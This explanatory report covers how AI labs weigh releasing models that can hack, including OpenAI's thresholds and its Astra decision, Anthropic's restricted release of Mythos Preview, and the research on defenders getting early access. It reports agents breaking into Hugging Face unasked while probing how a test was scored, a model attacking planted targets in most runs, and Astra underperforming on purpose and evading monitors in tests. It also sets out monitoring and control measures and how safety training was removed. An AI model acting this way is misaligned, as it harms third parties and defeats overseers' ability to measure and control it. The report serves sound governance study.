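# How AI labs decide when to release models that can hack

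## What a model release is, and why hacking ability changes the decision

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the software that runs it. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called AI labs. A lab releases a model, or deploys it externally, when it lets people outside the company use it. For years, labs released models much as other companies launch software, with some safety testing beforehand. Then in April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to chosen organisations and not to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. OpenAI has since delayed a release for similar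 reasons. The dispute is over how and when such models should reach the public.

### Forms of release

A lab has roughly five options, and they differ in how much the lab can still do afterwards.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Everything, including whether the model runs at all | Yes |
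| Restricted release | Chosen organisations; no public access | Who has an account, what the model refuses, records of use | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Staged release | Successively larger groups, with a check between stages | The size and date of the next stage | Future stages, yes; past ones only if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Public release through the company's servers | Anyone who signs up | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans, later changes to the model | Mostly |
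| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Licence terms, and in practice little else | No |

The table mixes the choice of who gets access with the choice of what they get. A lab can release a model in stages whether it offers downloadable weights or access on its own servers, but it can reverse a stage only if the model stays on its servers.

Internal deployment carries risks of its own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that labs often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can get powers no customer has, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Outsiders see none of this unless the company tells them. The danger is real enough: Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing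 AI models, and that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated that model. Keeping a model from the public stops strangers from misusing it, then, but does nothing about what the model might do on the company's own machines. (The word "deployment" hides the difference. Most of the definitions reviewed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) could cover more than public release, and some explicitly include internal use.)

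When a model stays on the developer's servers, users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never hold the weights. People call this hosted access reversible because the developer can screen requests, ban accounts, retrain the model or switch it off. For hacking, though, it is only partly reversible, because banning a user does not take back an attack program the model has already written for them.

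Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the model, alter it, host it themselves and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes checks before release. In one experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Running a large model costs more. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally at $200,000 or more, and argues that release only makes a model available, while money, skill and documentation determine who can use it. These barriers presumably stop a hobbyist sooner than a state or a rich criminal group, and anyone can rent the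 chips instead of buying them.

### Flaw, zero-day, exploit, patch

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers didn't intend. One remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers on the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived so the sender can resend only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of those gaps. When a report arrives, the code deletes any gaps it fills and adds any new gap further along to the end of the list. Carlini and colleagues explain that the code checked whether the end of the reported range was valid but didn't check the start.

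This did no harm unless a single report deleted the one remaining gap and also added a new one. The code would then attach the new entry to one that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. For a report to do both, its range had to start below the gap and also above everything the receiver had acknowledged so far. Those requirements would contradict each other if the byte numbers could grow without limit, but they are 32-bit integers, which wrap round to zero after reaching their maximum. If an attacker sets the start about two billion (2^31) away from where it belongs, both comparisons come out true.

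The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, until someone noticed it. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw to break into a system or take it over. The OpenBSD attack is milder. Anyone can keep a machine down by repeatedly sending it a malformed packet. A patch is a fix published by the software's maintainers. OpenBSD (2026) issued one for this flaw on 25 March, noting that invalid packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. The patch was three lines of code, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, and it came out two weeks before the flaw made headlines, so users who had installed it were already safe.

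Fixing this flaw requires the same knowledge as exploiting it, namely which packet crashes the machine and why. In Anthropic's tests, the model read the source code, guessed where a bug might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a sample exploit and steps to reproduce it. Both a maintainer and a criminal would want that report. Anthropic had not trained the model for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting. A lab that improves a model's programming ability should therefore expect its hacking ability to improve too.

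After finding a flaw, a defender has more work left than an attacker. An attacker with a working exploit can use it at once, while a defender still has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, publish it and get it onto every affected machine. Publishing the fix also helps attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the patch as a roadmap to the bug. The paper studies N-days, which are flaws that are already public but that many owners have not yet fixed. The patch gap is the period in which those owners remain exposed. Researchers normally report a flaw to the maintainers in private and wait, usually 90 days, before publishing it, so that a fix can be ready by the time attackers read about the flaw.

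### When security sets the date

Suppose a lab had a model able to find the OpenBSD flaw, and opened it to everyone on 1 March 2026. Any customer who asked the right question could have crashed OpenBSD machines at will, and their owners would have had no patch to install. Had the lab opened the same model to the same customers on 1 April, every owner who had kept up with patches would have been safe. The model is identical in both cases. (A single flaw makes this look neater than it is. A model that finds thousands will always find some that nobody has fixed yet, so no date brings the risk to zero.)

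A lab that treats release as a security decision sets the date by asking who could do what with the model, from when, and against which defences. "Who" includes patient attackers who will spend a week trying to get round the refusals, as well as ordinary customers. "What" means what the model adds, because if attackers can already get an equal model elsewhere, waiting protects nobody. The defences include the lab's own, such as filters and monitoring, and other people's, such as the patches that hospitals and power companies have installed, but the lab can test only its own.

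On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its model Astra. Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's own rules, and the company paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the Critical level and that it had to guard against both malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. It had also concluded that the safeguards it had meanwhile built and tested were good enough for release. Astra would be generally available, but access for advanced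 security work would go first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A product calendar works in the opposite direction. The company picks a date because the model is good enough to sell, the servers are ready or a rival is about to launch, and the safety tests have to fit in before it. A bad result may add a filter but seldom moves the launch. The leading labs have changed less than Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026) suggested when it described them as treating their software "less like consumer products and more like digital weaponry". Labs sell versions of their models to the public, which arms makers do not usually do, and OpenAI announced that Astra would be available "soon" less than four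 weeks after the warning.

### History: GPT-2 and the first theories of release

The first well-known case of a lab withholding a language model as too dangerous was in 2019, when the concern was fake text. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word of internet text, but published only a 124-million-parameter version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the feared uses of the full model as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the full model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue.

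In May OpenAI called this approach staged release and published a version with 355 million parameters, while sharing larger ones with selected partners. A version with 774 million followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The full model came out in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI reported that readers in a Cornell University survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). It also reported that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and that OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which was not enough to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

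It is hard to tell from that last finding whether the staged release prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes critics who made more specific points. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models of this kind were the best tools for spotting the text they produced. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, though it might be valuable as a precedent. Cohen's objection applies almost unchanged to models that can hack, since a lab that withholds one also withholds it from defenders. But a lab that delays such a model can wait for software flaws to be patched, whereas fake news had no equivalent fix, so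 it was never clear what would have to happen before the waiting could end.

AI labs mostly did not follow the precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the industry settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, until Anthropic's decision in April 2026.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to models, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane thought the debate focused too much on which information to publish and which to hide. He argued that there is no right amount to disclose about software with both good and bad uses, because users know either too little to run it or enough to run it for any purpose. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about a chatbot's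 offensive output had published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, but determined users could find a substitute online.

Shevlane's solution treats a model as a tool as well as a piece of information. If the model runs on the developer's server, people can use the tool without having the information needed to rebuild it. The developer then needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding it. Without this second set, use controls do little, because anyone who can retrain a model can train the refusals out of it. Shevlane answered the complaint that this approach concentrates power in developers by saying that they could hand decisions about access to others, or governments could regulate them.

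*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control, while each step back leaves more power with a few rich companies. Release plans that depend on secrecy can also fail. The paper gives the example of Stability AI, which in 2022 meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server first and publish the weights later, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

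### Four views

People who accept that hacking ability is dangerous still disagree about how a model that has it should reach the public. In April 2026, Anthropic held its model back and gave defenders of important software a head start, so they could find and patch flaws before attackers had anything as good. OpenAI has leaned towards releasing broadly, with safeguards that block dangerous requests and looser limits for defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some security experts and open-source developers would rather release the model so that every defender can use it, not only a company's chosen partners. Others would take the decision away from the labs, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues for rules that go beyond voluntary company decisions.

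## How labs turn test results into a release decision

All four views respond to the fact that labs mostly make release decisions under safety rules they wrote themselves. The leading labs' rules share a basic design. Each company describes in advance a level of ability that would be dangerous, called a capability threshold. It tests new models for that level and plans stronger protections for any model that reaches it.

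OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity, and for AI that speeds up AI research. They are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ransomware attack that closes one hospital falls far below that level, and OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The cyber conditions in the two documents are nearly identical, though, and OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

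OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In it, the company wrote that none of its models had yet reached the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before one did. On 18 August 2026, after OpenAI had begun to suspect that its model Astra was Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later in an announcement that still linked to the 2025 version, and it appears not to have published a new version since.

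### High and Critical

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating attacks from start to finish on targets with reasonable defences, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. The danger in both cases is that attackers could run more attacks at once. Skilled hackers are scarce, so a criminal group with three of them can run only a few break-ins at a time. A High model would do the work of the extra hackers the group cannot hire.

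Critical also has two conditions, and either is enough. The first is that the model, with suitable tools but no human help, can find and write working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use. (A hardened system is one whose owners have patched it, switched off what they don't need and isolated programs from one another.) The second is that the model, given a broad goal, can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. At this level, OpenAI worries that one person acting alone could launch unprecedented attacks on military or industrial systems.

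Neither definition contains a number, so it is unclear how many systems count as "many" or how good a "reasonable" defence is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also pointed out that a model could greatly boost human hackers before it automated their work. This last objection seems the most serious because a tool that made every hacker ten times faster would do much of the damage OpenAI fears without automating anything from end to end. OpenAI could still call such a model High, since the two routes are only examples of how a bottleneck might disappear, but the wording doesn't require it to.

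### From a score to a finding

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and can test earlier versions during training if it expects danger sooner. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a variant that hardly ever refuses, turn its settings up to the maximum and connect it to the best available scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

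OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the scores are low, the group can end the review there. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts or tests by outside organisations. The group then bases its judgement on all the evidence rather than on any single score.

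Many tests can only show that a model is below a threshold. A model that cannot exploit a simple program will not break into a hardened one, but a model that can exploit the simple program may still fail on the hardened one. Once a model passes all the easy tests, they can no longer rule out that it is over the threshold. OpenAI reports that it has treated models in this position as over a threshold, even without direct evidence that they were.

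### What each level demands

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect its weights against theft during development. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and safeguards against misalignment before deploying it internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues something its developer did not intend.

For misuse, OpenAI has to argue that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm, which it can do in three ways. It can show that users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid). It can show that monitoring will catch offenders before they do too much damage. Or it can show that the people with access will not misuse it, which is the reasoning behind identity checks and looser limits for known defenders. The framework suggests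 ways to test each argument, such as measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes or trying to open a batch of accounts without being noticed.

To argue that the risk from misalignment is low, OpenAI might similarly show that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop a harmful action in time, or that the surrounding system gives the model no way to act on the outside world.

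Staff describe all this in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's procedure calls for a target for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't give any targets, and its lists of safeguards are only examples. The 2025 critique found the suggested safeguards against misuse reasonable but thought it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The framework describes the kind of evidence OpenAI will consider but not what result would make it refuse a release.

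The 2025 framework lists no safeguards for the Critical level, even as examples. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. Leadership can accept any remaining risk, reject the group's advice, or decide without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

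The board ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, and can report suspected breaches of the rules. Outside testing isn't required, but OpenAI commits to bringing in testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available.

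### Why Critical applies before release

The Critical threshold applies during development because keeping a model from the public does not protect the developer's own machines. A model that can break into hardened systems may also be able to break into the systems it runs on. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model. It also warns that if a model can get past its isolation and monitoring, the company could be unable to track any of the other risks.

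In July 2026, OpenAI agents, meaning models working through tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the model had no customers yet.

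Capability tests are risky almost by design, because testers want to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI said the safeguards on its public products at the time of the break-in would have prevented it. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using models with weaker safeguards than the public was.

The incident also shows a gap in the thresholds. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it has designated Critical, took no part in the break-in. The model that broke into Hugging Face must therefore have been below Critical, the level at which the framework halts development. It only had to be able to defeat the systems in its way, rather than many hardened critical systems, and be inclined to try. A threshold that measures only ability will miss some of these cases.

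OpenAI's response went well beyond models at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed this work case by case to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer.

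The company also changed its standing rules. Model-written code must now run in stronger isolation, and OpenAI has designed its networks so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and left some training and test runs unmonitored. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it rated High. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

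OpenAI also built a new test from the incident. It planted tempting targets in the security systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the planted targets in 56% of runs that imitated the original test, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same result as one that wasn't inclined to cheat.

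By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. The 2025 framework has rules for all three, but most of its detail is about what must be in place before release.

### The Astra decision

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical. The next day it announced the finding and the partial pause, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

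On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold while engineers moved it into more secure environments, starting with safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as OpenAI's first in any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later, it linked the two more directly, writing that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems.

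OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. On 3 September, four weeks after the first finding, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Applying the threshold took considerable judgement. Besides automated tests, OpenAI cited expert-led work in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into working attacks. Two systems are not "many", so OpenAI must have inferred from these results what Astra could probably do to other systems. This was a cautious reading of an ambiguous rule, because a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have insisted on evidence from more systems first.

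Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development is less clear. It stopped much of the work, but it let Astra work continue wherever the new security controls were in place, and smaller training runs went on. In its defence, OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical until September, and the controls it introduced on 7 August could count as a first draft of a Critical standard. But on 28 August it restarted a large training run that was part of its work on future versions of Astra, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical and what it thought a Critical model required.

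Those requirements were broad. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The announcement cited test results as support but didn't say what score would count as passing. On a generous reading, OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to specify a standard, but it has not yet done so if the promise meant a standard that Astra could have failed.

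OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, describes a weakness in monitoring the model. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall.

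A model's ability to fail tests on purpose without detection matters more for later release decisions than for this one, because Astra had already reached the top cyber threshold and would have gained nothing by hiding its hacking ability. But the procedure begins with test scores, so a model with this ability could stay below a threshold it has in fact crossed. Under the framework, if a model may be holding back, OpenAI is to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. With a model as capable as Astra, that limit may be so high that OpenAI learns very little from the test.

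### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic made the best-known decision to withhold a model that can hack, yet its written rules have no threshold for hacking. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI systems in positions where they could do great damage, and one the automation of research. A model that can hack would come under the policy only indirectly, for instance if Anthropic relied on it so heavily that the model could sabotage the company's work.

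In its notes on the April and May revisions to its policy, Anthropic (2026) does not mention removing a cyber threshold. The April decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview therefore looks like a judgement made outside the policy's table of thresholds. The policy allows for this, and Anthropic clarified in April that it can pause development even where the policy does not require it.

The policy mostly requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on its models, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it finds that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is stricter as written, because it requires the company to halt the work rather than publish a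 document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does include a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a cyber threshold. Before a model that reaches it can be generally released, an internal governance body must approve a written argument that the model is safe enough.

| Company | Trigger for hacking ability | What follows | Who decides |
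|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Weight security during development; misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, or runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Halt in development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; safeguards during development as well as before release | The same |
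| Anthropic | None | Nothing automatic; the company may still hold a model back | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | Written safety case before general release | A governance body inside the company |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's policy. After this officer and the chief executive approve a Risk Report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

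Anthropic acted outside its thresholds again in November. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Anthropic's policy page, updated two days later, still listed version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). A lab can evidently be just as cautious without a cyber threshold as with one. But without a written rule, outsiders have nothing to hold the lab to, and the people who chose the pause are free to end it.

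### Judges in their own case

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests, built the safeguards and decided they were good enough. The person with the final say also runs the business that earns money from the release. The decision can go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith, because at each step someone has to interpret a word like "many" or "sufficiently", and people who have worked for months on a product tend to interpret it in the product's favour.

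The Astra case is some evidence that the rules constrain OpenAI. They led the company to announce an unwelcome finding within a day, delay a valuable model, and devote a lot of computing power and engineering time to the problem. OpenAI told Fortune that the two-week pause was evidence that it was "pacing model development". Still, the one time OpenAI has applied its highest cyber threshold, it approved the release within a month, which could reflect either good safeguards or a flexible standard. There would be stronger evidence that the rules constrain OpenAI if it tested its safeguards, found them inadequate and held the model back for half a year.

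Outsiders also had little chance to object before the release. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI left the details of its safeguard tests for the system card, the technical report published with a model at launch. It released the model two days later. External testers had tried to break the safeguards, but under the framework they had no vote on the release.

There is also some doubt about who does this work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July, shortly before the Astra finding, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is true, someone at OpenAI ran the tests in August and reported an inconvenient result.

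According to the 2025 critique, misuse of a hacking model is relatively low-stakes as long as the model stays on the company's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is fair for ordinary crime that builds up slowly, but it is less reassuring for Critical models, because OpenAI defined that level by unprecedented attacks, and the first one might be large.

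Outside assessments of Anthropic's approach are mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it will not follow, but raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

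Anthropic does more to address the criticism that labs judge themselves, by bringing in outsiders. Its policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see nearly everything and publish their criticisms. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

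*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some and wants legislation to require them. Such evaluators could have read OpenAI's Safeguards Report in August, before the decision, and told the public if the evidence was thin. That would fix much of the secrecy problem, but the chief executive would still make the decision unless the law also gave someone else the power to block a release.

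## The case for holding a model back while defenders patch

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of an argument about timing, though no written rule required it to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, predicts that at the current pace of AI progress other developers will soon have models that hack equally well, and that some of those developers may not care about releasing them safely. If so, no single lab can keep the ability from attackers permanently, and it can only influence who gets it first and how long they have it before others do. The people who maintain operating systems, browsers and banking software should therefore get it first and use that time to fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

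In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly with no safeguards against misuse. The argument for holding a model back depends on attackers having no comparable model in the meantime, and on defenders installing fixes before attackers get one.

### Why the order of access matters

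*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical game to show why a better model doesn't help attackers and defenders equally, and so why it matters who gets it first. In the game, a lab can give its new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks early, or give it to nobody. An attacker and a defender then race over the same flaw. The attacker has to find it and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere.

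Each player attempts one step a week, and the model they use determines the chance that the attempt succeeds. A step with a one-in-four chance takes four weeks on average, so adding up the inverses of the chances gives the average length of the whole job. The paper's estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, give these times for a single flaw:

| Player and model | Steps | Average time |
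|---|---|---|
| Attacker with Mythos Preview | Find, exploit | 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks |
| Defender with Mythos Preview | Find, patch, test, ship | 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker with Opus 4.6 | Find, exploit | 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker finishes about three weeks before the patch even ships. If the attacker is still using the older model, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready, on average, though luck decides many individual races. (Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it.)

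In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone lowered the frequency to 0.26. Withholding it from everyone creates no gap between the two sides, because both stay on GPT-4o.

With two flaws to fix at once, the lab's best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks, which would have run from 7 April to 22 September. The exact length deserves little weight. The chances in the table came from five instances of GPT-5.1, which estimated them from benchmark results while each playing a different kind of security expert. The researchers also chose the penalty for delay, picking one from the range where the lab faces a real trade-off. A higher penalty shortens the window. The window also doubled when the number of flaws rose from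 one to two, and Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws.

The general conclusion is more robust. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the estimates for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, giving defenders early access was the best option in 95% of cases. But the game assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind for the whole early-access window. The gap would close early if a rival started selling an equal model, say in the third week.

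*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that by 30 April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found another developer's model roughly as good as Anthropic's restricted model at expert-level hacking tasks. The paper concludes that restricting one model still gives defenders extra time against particular exploits for particular products, but much less against a general skill that has already spread. Anthropic could accept most of this, since it gave the model to the makers of particular products so that they could fix specific flaws.

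Anthropic's case for withholding a model would be harder to defend by the standard in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which asks anyone claiming that a restriction gives defenders time to name the groups it delays, list what each could use instead, and say what protection will be in place by when. In its announcements, Anthropic estimates when rival companies will catch up, but it doesn't distinguish an intelligence service, which might build or steal its own model, from a criminal gang, which would have to wait for a public one. The restriction probably delays the gang longer, so its value depends partly on which of the two does more damage.

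### Differential access

Policy researchers had described a general version of this strategy in 2025 and called it differential access. Developers control who can use AI systems with advanced hacking ability so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Ordinary misuse prevention often considers only what a criminal could do with the model. Under differential access, a developer also has to identify which defenders could use the model safely and help them get it, even when it is too dangerous for nearly everyone else. Otherwise, the most determined attackers will get similar tools while the defenders who obeyed the rules go without.

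The theory offers three options, which shade into one another:

| Option | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The model's hacking ability is modest, or open models already match it | Everyone, with funding or early access to encourage important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or high, but many defenders could use the model well | Vetted defenders, in tiers, with identity checks and monitoring | Slow and complicated to run; small organisations may fall behind |
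| Deny by default | The model could give a small group the powers of a state's hackers | A few defenders under close supervision; at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

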